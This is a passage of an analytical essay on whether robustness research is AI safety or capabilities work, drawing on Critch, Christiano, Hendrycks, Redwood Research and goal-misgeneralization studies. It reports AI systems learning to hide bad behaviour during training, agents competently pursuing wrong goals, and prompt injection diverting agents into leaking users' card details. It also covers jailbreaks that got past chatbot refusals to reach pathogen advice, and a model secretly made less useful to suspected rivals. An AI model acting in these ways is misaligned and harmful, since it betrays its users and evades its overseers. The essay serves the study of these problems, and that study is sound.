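The disagreement about harm is harder to settle. Gleave worried that if training rewards bad behaviour even for a while, part of the system might come to work against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or only train it to hide. Wolf and colleagues found a related but much milder problem. When they started each round from the language model produced by earlier rounds, the model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the original model was more reliable but left less flexibility for optimisation. So damage can outlast the error that caused it, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the models learned to conceal anything.

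Gleave proposed a precaution that fits this result. Developers would train the chatbot against the current reward model, collect ratings of its answers, and use them to correct the reward model. They would then return the chatbot to its earlier state and train it again with the corrected reward model. Ideally, the final chatbot would never have earned a reward for the bad behaviour. He expected this to need many more ratings than ordinary RLHF.

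The two sides are closer on stakes than their exchange might suggest. Gleave and McLean themselves describe a self-driving car whose reward model gives +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and, because of an error, +3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker with stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make a crash score well. Greenblatt said that his objection assumed low-stakes mistakes and that adversarial training and similar work seemed good for avoiding disasters. Retraining is little help if a judge's first error lets through an irreversible action. It also fails when people can't recognise the bad outputs, even if each one does little harm. The case for robust judges is therefore strongest in these two situations and considerably weaker for a chatbot whose mistakes users can see and report.

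### Are image attacks a good model for this?

Hendrycks and Woodside defend the focus on altered photographs in adversarial robustness research, even though these look quite unlike a chatbot exploiting a reward model. Pixel values can vary continuously, so an attacker can calculate which changes will do most damage. Text consists of separate words, and attacks on it were weaker when they wrote in 2022. They expect attacks to become stronger as AI improves, and think images let researchers practise against a powerful optimiser now. But they also report that little seemed to carry over between image and text defences.

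The restriction on the attacker is different too. A chatbot in training can write anything, whereas an attacker changing an image must stay within a size limit ε. Developers often penalise KL divergence, but this only limits how far the chatbot's answers drift on average, so any one answer can still be very strange. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a system's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. In their experiment, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance.

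In other ways, image researchers work on a harder problem than safety requires. They usually count every wrong label as a failure, but a system that judges whether actions are dangerous might be safe enough despite many small errors, as long as it never approved a catastrophic action. Gleave and McLean consider image classifiers a poor stand-in for advanced AI, and prefer research on highly capable systems under realistic attacks, such as their own attacks on Go programs.

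One finding from image research does seem relevant to judges. Gleave and McLean cite work from 2017 in which networks trained against small image changes resisted the usual attacks but still failed on adversarial examples made for a different network. Passing the usual tests therefore didn't show that the weakness was gone. Developers who train a main system against a helper could make the same mistake, so they need to check the result with a judge that wasn't used in training. Gao and colleagues used their gold model for this, and experiments like theirs test the safety argument much more directly than work on another defence against small changes to photographs.

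## The opposing case: reliability mainly brings deployment forward

Andrew Critch accepts that robustness research is about safety. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he complained that people who worry about extinction often say self-driving cars aren't really an AI safety topic, and he asked what does count as AI safety if keeping a car from crashing doesn't. But he thinks more robustness research would do very little to prevent human extinction. He argues that companies will work on robustness anyway, because they can't sell products that break whenever conditions change, and that they will mostly use the progress to release products sooner.

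### Critch's scores

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten research areas out of 10. By "existential safety" he means preventing AI from posing risks as bad as human extinction or worse. One of the areas is out-of-distribution robustness, or robustness to distribution shift. These are his scores for that area and four others:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
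|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He bases helpfulness on the products and services the research is likely to lead to, without assuming that only people worried about extinction will use the results. He bases neglect on how an area's technical progress compares with the progress he thinks it needs, so even a fashionable area can be neglected. His forecast of a 1/10 neglect score for 2030 therefore implies that researchers will have made most of the necessary progress by then, which is a stronger claim than that many people will be working on the problem.

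In the interview, Critch saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon, given their commercial interests, would ignore problems such as a car trained in dry weather having to drive in rain. He therefore thought another idea about these problems would make no particular difference to existential risk. He also criticised robustness researchers, saying they seldom think hard about society and human values, which leaves them collectively blind to the consequences of the technology they help to build.

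Critch expects companies to fix the failures for which they are clearly responsible, but he is more worried about harm that arises between organisations and is nobody's fault in particular. For instance, a patient may get a huge medical bill because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient each assumed that somebody else had checked the insurance cover. He thinks powerful AI systems with different owners could cause a catastrophe in a similar way, and that deploying reliable products sooner leaves less time to agree on international treaties.

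Critch made the point about treaties when discussing alignment research, which he also considers generally unhelpful to existential safety. His case against robustness is part of a broader case against research that helps one company's AI do what one customer wants. Anyone who rejects robustness research for his reasons but still values alignment research needs to explain why those reasons don't apply to both.

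The two halves of the argument are also in tension. If companies would soon have made the same advance themselves, an extra researcher adds little safety and doesn't bring release forward much. Both effects are large only if the researcher does something that companies wouldn't have done for a long time. Critch's score of 1/10 is consistent with this, since it means that the research is nearly useless for his purpose, not that it is dangerous. He told critics that he wasn't asking anyone to fear robustness research for speeding up AI, and he gave the area 4/10 for what it can teach people who worry about extinction.

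Critch illustrated its educational value with a calculation. Suppose people carry out an AI operation a million times, and it might cause a catastrophe each time. To be even 55% sure that it never does, they need each operation to be safe with a probability of 0.55^(1/1,000,000), or about 99.99994%. He asked how anyone could know this after 1,000 safe trials in a controlled setting, when the setting is changing. Even if nothing changed, 1,000 trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), and that is about 5,000 times the rate this calculation allows.

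Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on learning from human feedback, replied that out-of-distribution robustness research is basically meant to answer this question, and he suspected that this was the core of their disagreement. He said that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it during training. If they are right, getting good behaviour to carry over from training to deployment would prevent a lot of harm, and Critch's score looks too low.

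### Does the argument apply to attackers?

Critch scored robustness to changing environments rather than to attackers. His commercial argument applies better to some attacks than to others, depending mainly on who is harmed when an attack succeeds.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, in order to divert it from its user's task. These attacks usually hurt the customer. If an AI travel agent reads a web page containing such instructions and sends the user's card details to a thief, the user will blame the company that sold the agent. Companies therefore have much the same reason to prevent prompt injection as carmakers have to make cars that work in the rain.

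Jailbreaks can be different. If a chatbot gives a stranger instructions for making a chemical weapon, the victims probably never bought anything from the company, and the chatbot still works for its customers. Fear of lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity gives the company some reason to prevent this, but not necessarily enough. Critch himself says markets are worst at preventing harm to outsiders, so he would have reason to score this kind of robustness as more neglected.

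His point about deployment may still apply, though, because a better safeguard can be all that a company still needs before launch. Anyone judging the research would then have to weigh the earlier release against the reduction in harm that the market neglects.

### Two models of release

Christiano's other objection was that Critch seemed to assume companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Critch confirmed that he more or less did. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company releases its product when reliability reaches 8, and that reliability starts at 6 and rises by 1 a year. The product comes out after two years. If new research adds 1 point at the start, the product comes out after one year, with the same reliability at release.

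Christiano thought it more plausible that companies consider several qualities together. Suppose this company releases its product when reliability plus speed reaches 10. Reliability stays at 6, while speed starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year, so release comes in year 4. The same research raises reliability to 7, so release comes in year 3. The released product is slower but more reliable than it would have been without the research.

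Release comes a year earlier in both examples. The models differ over whether the public also gets a more reliable product, and a single formula covers both. Say that reliability rises by a each year and speed by c, and that a point of speed counts for w times as much as a point of reliability in the decision to release. Overall quality then rises by a + wc a year, so research that adds b points of reliability brings release forward by

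b/(a + wc) years

The product misses out on that much ordinary progress in reliability, which is worth ab/(a + wc) points. Subtracting this from b leaves the gain in reliability at release:

b · wc/(a + wc)

None of the reliability gain remains at release in Critch's model, because w is zero, while all of it remains in the example of Christiano's model, because a is zero. If both qualities improve by 1 point a year and count equally, a 1-point advance in reliability brings release forward by six months and makes the released product half a point more reliable than it would otherwise have been.

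Critch replied that reliability matters so much in decisions to deploy real-world technology that it is roughly right to treat it as the only factor. That is probably fair for products whose failures kill people, because regulators and courts won't accept speed as compensation for unreliability. It seems less accurate for cheap software. Air Canada, for example, deployed a chatbot that was unreliable enough to invent a refund policy.

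Evidence that unreliability stops companies from adopting AI agents would fit both models, because in both of them more reliability means earlier release. A better test would be to compare how reliable similar products were at release and see whether that level rose as reliability became easier to achieve. Self-driving cars are one place to look, since companies had to decide when the cars were safe enough to carry passengers.

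Both models also keep the standard for release fixed, although research might raise it. Critch thinks technical research helps existential safety mainly by showing that AI companies can achieve something people want from them, which makes it harder for the companies to call a legal requirement for it unreasonable. He credits research on fairness and interpretability with this effect, and robustness research could have it too. Suppose the new research in Critch's model leads a regulator to demand a reliability of 9 instead of 8. Reliability now starts at 7, so the product still comes out in year 2, as it would have without the research, but it is one point more reliable. Research that a regulator can turn into a test or a minimum standard may therefore be worth more than research that only improves one company's product.

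### Commercial value and general capabilities

Christiano and Hendrycks later disagreed online about a closely related question. Christiano argued that unreliability keeps people from using machine learning in many applications, so any robustness research that works in practice makes products more valuable and, in that sense, has capabilities externalities.

Hendrycks answered that making a product more valuable isn't the same as raising its general capabilities. He measured the general capabilities of image models by their ImageNet accuracy, because it predicts performance on many other tasks, and adversarial robustness methods lowered that accuracy. On this view, research that makes a model resist attacks may well help it sell, but it hasn't made AI more intelligent.

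He accepted that safety is commercially valuable, and that improving it could bring catastrophic risks closer even with no gain in capabilities. But he considered this effect far smaller than that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought the same reasoning would count against even talking about extinction, since that draws attention to AI and might attract investment, and he didn't think this was a reason to keep quiet.

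One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that the effect isn't always small. He said that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, made ChatGPT arrive far earlier. He said this made Google more competitive and brought billions of dollars into AI. He is largely describing the effects of a popular product and the money it attracted. Hendrycks can reply that InstructGPT raised general capabilities, because he counts helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions among them. But if helpfulness counts, general capabilities and commercial value are harder to separate than his answer to Christiano implies.

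Christiano put more of the blame on how OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and open to everyone. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity. If he is right, a company can use safety research without setting off a race, and the decision to release matters more than the research.

He was also less interested in avoiding all side effects. He would value a project by its safety progress minus some constant times how much it accelerates capabilities, so ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities would usually beat one unit of safety with none. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument from first principles. But Critch's case also needs an estimate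 like this, because a delay of a few weeks would do little to help anyone negotiate a treaty.

Hendrycks conceded that if adversarial robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should then work on other things. He thought that what counts as safety research should depend on the latest experimental results, so the same work could be classified differently as those results changed.

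This argument brings Hendrycks closer to Critch's position than he may have intended. If researchers should leave an area because plenty of other people will do the work, it doesn't matter whether those people want better ImageNet accuracy or more sales. Critch thinks people already work on out-of-distribution robustness because it helps sell products. Hendrycks has a better defence for adversarial robustness, because a method that makes a model less accurate on ordinary photographs is hard to sell to customers who don't face attacks.

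### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that some safety measures could make matters worse by working for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

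Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. In a footnote, the three philosophers suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
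4. We shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

The opposing case implies that we shouldn't provide safety measures that delay failure. Suppose an AI system gains one unit of power each year and has a 20% chance of failing catastrophically in any year. On average, the first failure comes in year 5. A measure that halves the annual risk delays it to year 10 on average, when the system is twice as powerful. If the damage grows with the square of the system's power, the expected damage from the first failure more than quadruples.

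This argument is about disasters that come too late, which is a different concern from Critch's worry that reliable products will be released too early. It doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous in future. Cappelen and colleagues mention adversarial training and resistance to prompt injection as AI safety measures, but they leave applying the argument to particular techniques for later work.

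Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimists' reply that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. If the annual risk in the example started at 20% and halved every year, there would be about a 65% chance that the system never failed. They answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can become. They add that near-perfect safety needs very precise control while damage doesn't, and that even if the two were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance. These are reasons to doubt that the risk would keep halving, but they don't show that failure is certain, which the argument as stated assumes.

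Another reply is that later failures matter too, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but we should obviously still do it. They respond that we are rarely so certain about later events. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and AI that seems safe might attract funding and bring the final disaster closer.

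The effect of robustness research depends heavily on how people would react to smaller failures, because an accident with a weak AI system slows development only if companies, customers or governments respond to it. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes a case in which they would. Without basic safety work, household robots would kill babies while cleaning, and nobody could make money from them. Research that prevents such accidents could then let companies build systems that look safe until they suddenly aren't. But a LessWrong comment on *AI Safety* noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising way to align advanced AI. If so, withholding robustness research would cause more accidents and might not slow anyone down.

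Another commenter complained that the paper overlooks the main safety measure proposed by some of those it criticizes, which is to pause or stop AI development. In the climber analogy, this would mean asking the climber to come down, and the argument includes no reason against doing so.

The argument's conclusion is also weaker for measures that reduce the damage from failure as well as its likelihood. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock, which would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell. They accept that this might be a great idea, because the fall could do less harm even from a greater height. Some robustness research may work like this. A car that detects fog it can't handle and pulls over may reach the market sooner, but it can also stop safely when the rest of the system fails.

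## Worst-case performance as the dividing line

Some researchers classify work that raises a system's average performance as capabilities research, and work that limits how badly it can fail as safety research. Teaching a self-driving car to pull over in fog it can't handle would count as safety research, because it reduces the harm from the car's worst trips without improving ordinary ones.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) associates capabilities with mean or best-case performance and safety with worst-case performance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same distinction and compares AI safety with the certification of aircraft electronics and medical devices, where good average performance isn't enough. If a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it fails are more informative about its safety than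 the score.

### Averages, worst cases and what lies between

Let the loss L be a number for how bad an output is. The expected loss is its average over the inputs a system meets in use:

E[L(f(x), y)]

The adversarial loss is the average of the maximum loss within a threat model. If Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make, it is

E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over δ in Δ

This is still partly an average, because it takes the worst change to each input and then averages over inputs.

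Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction q of cases. It equals the expected loss when q is 1 and approaches the largest possible loss as q shrinks towards zero. If changes to each input are drawn at random from Δ, the CVaR over those changes, averaged over inputs, lies between the expected loss and the adversarial loss.

Suppose an assistant carries out 1,000 tasks and makes no mistake in 990 of them, a $100 mistake in nine and a $10,000 mistake in one. The expected loss is $10.90 per task, the CVaR (average loss) for the worst 1% of tasks is $1,090, and the worst case is $10,000. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* mentions another intermediate measure, the quantile. Here the 99.5% quantile is $100, and it would still be $100 if the largest mistake had cost $10 million.

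Rare failures matter more when a system gets many chances to fail. If it fails with probability p on each of n independent tries, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 5,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.3%. Keeping it below 1% over 5,000 tries would require a failure rate of about one in 500,000. The formula assumes the tries are independent. If someone sends one randomly chosen request 5,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 0.1%. An attacker who learns from each attempt may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts.

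### When an average is good enough

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting in which developers need to worry only about average performance. A situation is low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little, so developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before it does anything irreversible. Greenblatt made much the same assumption when he argued that developers could correct a reward model as errors appeared.

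Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions before developers can retrain on new data, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned one by no more than some constant times

ρk√T

Suppose we ignore the constant, a decision can cost at most $1, and k is 100. A million decisions could then cost up to $100,000 more than an aligned system's would, or an average of 10 cents each. For 100 million decisions, this average limit falls to 1 cent. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the limit for a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to offer any reassurance.

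The standard proof of such a limit covers only convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a solution that is only better than nearby ones. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming.

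Christiano had already considered high stakes in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. During training, a judge can examine any sequence of observations and actions, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Once the system is in use, there is no time to ask the judge. Christiano measures a system by its probability of catastrophe and the total reward it earns if there is none.

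In principle, developers could search every possible environment for one in which the system causes a catastrophe, penalise that behaviour in training, and repeat until they found no more. Christiano notes that this would work for a competent learner, but that the search would take exponentially long. He suggests replacing it with an adversary, a second AI system that invents situations and wins if the first system causes a catastrophe. Before each real episode, the first system must win N of these games in a row. Developers then hope that if the adversary can't make the system cause a catastrophe, real situations can't either.

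They may well be wrong. In a 2018 post on techniques for optimising worst-case performance, Christiano pointed out that failures might become exponentially harder to find. Suppose the first takes two seconds and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and a second year would add only one. The real world is far more varied than any training process, so it could still produce many others.

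The post discusses two other approaches. Verification means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour, but it is hard to write down what counts as bad and very hard to prove anything about a large network. Transparency means looking inside the model for signs of how it might fail. Christiano thought the approaches might work better together, for example by using transparency to guide the adversary's search.

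### Benign and malign failures

Christiano doesn't think developers can or must prevent every worst-case failure. His 2018 post calls a failure benign if a system performs poorly in a new situation because it doesn't know what to do, and malign if the system continues to behave competently but in the service of an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, but malign ones are dangerous even when nothing else in the situation is, because the system's abilities are working against people.

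A failure can be benign even if it helps an outside attacker. By this definition, an altered photograph that fools a classifier normally causes a benign failure, and so does a jailbreak that confuses a chatbot. Much adversarial robustness research therefore addresses failures that Christiano considered important but didn't expect anyone to eliminate. He was mainly interested in malign failures, and was more hopeful about preventing them even in the worst case.

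He was hopeful because training develops only the abilities that a model uses on its training data, so a malign failure has to rely on mechanisms that were already active on that data. Developers who understood those mechanisms might recognise the danger before the model misbehaved.

*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a forum question, turns this into the stronger conjecture that a system too far from its training data to be aligned won't act intelligently either. One reply firmly rejected this, because a system whose machinery works as it did in training may still aim at a different goal in a new setting. Another pointed out that the assumptions behind a model's good behaviour could fail before those behind its skills.

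Researchers have also described this as a difference between capability robustness, which means staying competent under distribution shift, and objective robustness, which means continuing to pursue the intended goal. A system with only capability robustness competently pursues the wrong goal after the shift.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places.

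The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so perfect average performance there couldn't show which goal the agent had learned.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes raw scores misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about preventing this failure, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. In tests, it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that simply cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

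Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall at the end or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure formally by comparing how likely the agent's behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how likely that behaviour would be if the agent were following a fixed rule. In a small grid-world test, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that walked to where its goal used to be, and about 7% to one that got stuck after its starting point moved.

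Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. But developers can only make this fix if they realise that the coin's position matters, and a real task may have many such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

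The agent could also ask for help when a level looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tried this in 2024 with CoinRun and a maze game. Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worse than simply asking for help after the agent had spent a long time on a level without finishing it. A level with a moved coin looks almost identical to an ordinary one, so a detector can miss the change that matters.

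The experiment suggests that making a system more competent in new settings isn't enough to make it safe, and could make a wrong goal more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues say that capability failures risk only accidents due to incompetence, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal could bring about arbitrarily bad situations. CoinRun shows that such goals can arise, but not how often they would in more realistic systems.

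### Redwood's attempt to eliminate a failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took up a project proposed by Christiano and tried to train a system never to make a particular kind of mistake. A language model had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing any physical injury to a character (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A classifier, a smaller model with 304 million parameters, scored each proposed sentence and blocked those it rated too likely to contain an injury. The team treated any injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

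They trained the first classifier on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the resulting examples to the training data each time:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to be one.
2. GPT-3 rewrote those examples in different words, and the team kept versions that still fooled the classifier.
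3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier took roughly twice as long to fool, but contractors could still do it in less than an hour on average.

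Ordinary performance didn't suffer. The final system blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.18%. This threshold also blocked roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but the language model could generate another sentence whenever one was blocked. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether such strict thresholds would reduce quality so little on more open-ended tasks.

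The measured failure rate on ordinary snippets didn't improve either. Both the original and final classifiers missed two of 2,447 injuries in a random sample of about 100,000 snippets. With only two misses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.01% to 0.3% of injuries, so the test couldn't have detected even a fairly large improvement. At the measured rate, a system that checked 150,000 snippets would have a 95% chance of missing at least one injury.

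The team later judged the project much less favourably. They had hoped to produce a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed, and they said they had fallen well short. In about 40 minutes, a colleague found a blatant failure, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team apologised for the positive tone of their original announcement.

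The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the team's attacks, without becoming more robust elsewhere. Contractors had mostly written borderline injuries, so the classifier saw few blatant injuries like those that later fooled it. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. They thought better choices might have produced better results, so they didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work.

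Their most important criticism for this dispute was that the task let a classifier fail simply because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A much bigger model would probably have done better, but that would have taught the team little about alignment. In Christiano's terms, they had been working on benign failures. They wanted future projects to study catastrophes that take competence to cause but that a system could avoid simply by not attempting them, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information.

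### How well does the line hold?

Redwood's project falls on the safety side of the line because it was designed to improve worst-case performance. But greater general capability would probably have advanced it, so even here the line doesn't keep safety separate from capabilities.

Worst-case performance doesn't separate safety work from commercial work either. Website engineers already measure percentile latency, such as the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, because customers notice slow pages. Payment companies and aircraft makers also have strong business reasons to prevent rare failures. Critch's argument that reliability leads to earlier deployment therefore applies to worst-case reliability too, perhaps especially where one failure would keep a product off the market.

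The line is easier to defend as a description of what companies neglect. *Defining alignment research* compares alignment with computer security. Building highly secure software takes different skills from ordinary programming, and usually happens only when it is a team's main priority. Capabilities researchers could work on worst-case behaviour, but they face pressure to sacrifice it for average performance. As with prompt injection and jailbreaks, how much they neglect it probably depends on whether failures would harm the company's own customers.

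A worst case also depends on the threat model. If an attacker may do anything, including changing a model's parameters, almost every system's worst case is total failure, so comparing worst cases is uninformative. The worst case found depends on what attackers look for. In Redwood's project, contractors trying to lower the classifier's score found mostly ambiguous injuries, but a researcher looking for blatant ones found some. To judge whether a project improves the worst case, a funder needs to know who looked for failures, what they were allowed to do and how long they spent.

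Better average performance can also make rare failures rarer. In the earlier example with 5,000 tries, cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.001% reduces the chance of any failure from 99.3% to about 5%, whatever the purpose of the research. But *Safetywashing* notes that greater capability can make misuse more harmful even as it prevents accidents.

A low average loss limits how often very large losses can occur. By Markov's inequality, if losses are never negative, the probability of a loss of at least t is no more than the expected loss divided by t. A system with an expected loss of $10 per task therefore has at most a one in 100,000 chance per task of losing $1 million or more. But this only helps if the average counts catastrophes at their full severity. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and its training penalty for a dangerous sentence may be no larger than for a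 clumsy one.

Even if developers weight each failure correctly, they can't estimate an average that depends on events too rare to appear in their tests. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features activate independently, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If they always activate together, it is 1%, so an accurate estimate requires understanding how the features are connected. In experiments so far, the method hasn't beaten importance sampling, which tests rare cases more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for the difference.

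Some recent work tries to limit harm by making systems more cautious, without making them more competent. In 2025, Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell presented an algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid irreversible errors. They proved that, under their assumptions, its performance approaches the mentor's while the share of decisions where it asks for help falls to zero. A 2026 paper by Sarah Liaw and Plaut gives similar guarantees without a mentor, but requires stronger assumptions and a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

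Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tried a simpler version with language model agents in 2025. Using only a prompt and no extra training, they told the agents that they could quit a task, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. An average safety score doesn't measure how bad the worst remaining failure would be, but the study is still a fairly clear example of safety work under the proposed line, because the agents caused less harm without becoming any better at their tasks.

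## Robust safeguards and robust task performance

The agents that could quit risky tasks became safer without getting better at their jobs. One could use the same distinction to classify robustness research, counting work on safeguards as safety research and work on task competence as mostly capabilities research. Robust safeguards limit what a chatbot will do, for example by making it refuse to help make a nerve agent however an attacker words the request. Robust task competence lets a coding agent do more, because it can keep working when it meets a damaged file or an unfamiliar software library.

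Distinguishing safeguards from task performance sometimes gives a clearer answer than asking whether research improves worst-case performance. A payment company that eliminates its rarest errors improves its worst-case performance, but it also gets better at processing payments. A filter that stops half of all jailbreaks still fails badly in the worst case, but its only purpose is to prevent harm.

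Some systems fit both descriptions. A malware detector's job is to stop attacks, so hardening it improves both the safeguard and its task performance. Methods developed for one purpose can also serve the other. A researcher may test a new kind of adversarial training on refusals, and a company may then use it to make a coding agent more reliable.

What a safeguard forbids also matters. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has a filter against distillation, in which people collect a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's safety reason for the filter is that competitors could release their copies without safeguards, but the filter also protects Anthropic's business. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* described a further measure that secretly made Fable 5 less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a rival frontier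 model. Anthropic later replaced this with a visible switch to a weaker model. Making such measures harder to evade isn't obviously safety research just because the company calls them safeguards.

### Prompt injection

Resistance to prompt injection is a borderline case, because an agent that ignores instructions hidden in a web page both avoids doing something harmful and does what its user asked. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 lists prompt injection under "agentic safety", together with malicious use of coding agents and automated influence operations. A customer choosing between agents might call the same property reliability.

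Successful attacks usually hurt the customer, but they can also hurt other people. A hijacked coding agent could insert a flaw into software that thousands of people use, and the company has less commercial reason to protect them.

Better protection may also lead customers to trust agents with more. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's published tests, reported that adaptive prompt injection attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, about a fivefold improvement. If customers responded by letting agents handle five times as much untrusted material, about as many attacks would succeed as before. Each one might also do more damage if customers had connected the agents to more of their accounts.

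Robustness research has the strongest claim to be safety research when it protects third parties or prevents irreversible damage. Other robustness research also prevents harm, but customers will pay for much of it.

### The argument from misuse

In 2023, Aidan O'Gara noted that others had already discussed why robustness matters when AI systems oversee other AI systems, and argued that misuse was another reason to work on it. Malicious people might use AI to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate public opinion or make biological weapons. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but attackers can often get round the refusals. If models become capable of serious harm before refusals become reliable, anyone with an account could get help causing that harm.

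O'Gara gave the example of students in an MIT class who got around chatbots' safeguards and obtained advice about potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. He accepted that the models of the time lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or search engine. He was concerned about later models and didn't expect a quick solution. After a decade of research, the best image classifiers still failed on three in ten inputs in a simple test with a limited attacker.

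His argument assumes that the most dangerous models run on companies' own servers. If people can download a model, they can retrain it to stop refusing, so robust refusals offer little protection. It also assumes that malicious people can access these models. If companies gave their best models only to trusted users, they would face fewer potential attackers.

O'Gara wanted robustness to count as one useful research direction in AI safety, which he expected to grow from a small field to one with perhaps 10,000 people. He didn't claim that robustness was the best thing for any particular person to work on. He also supported removing dangerous information from training data, making companies legally liable for harm, and improving society's defences against pandemics and hacking.

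### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

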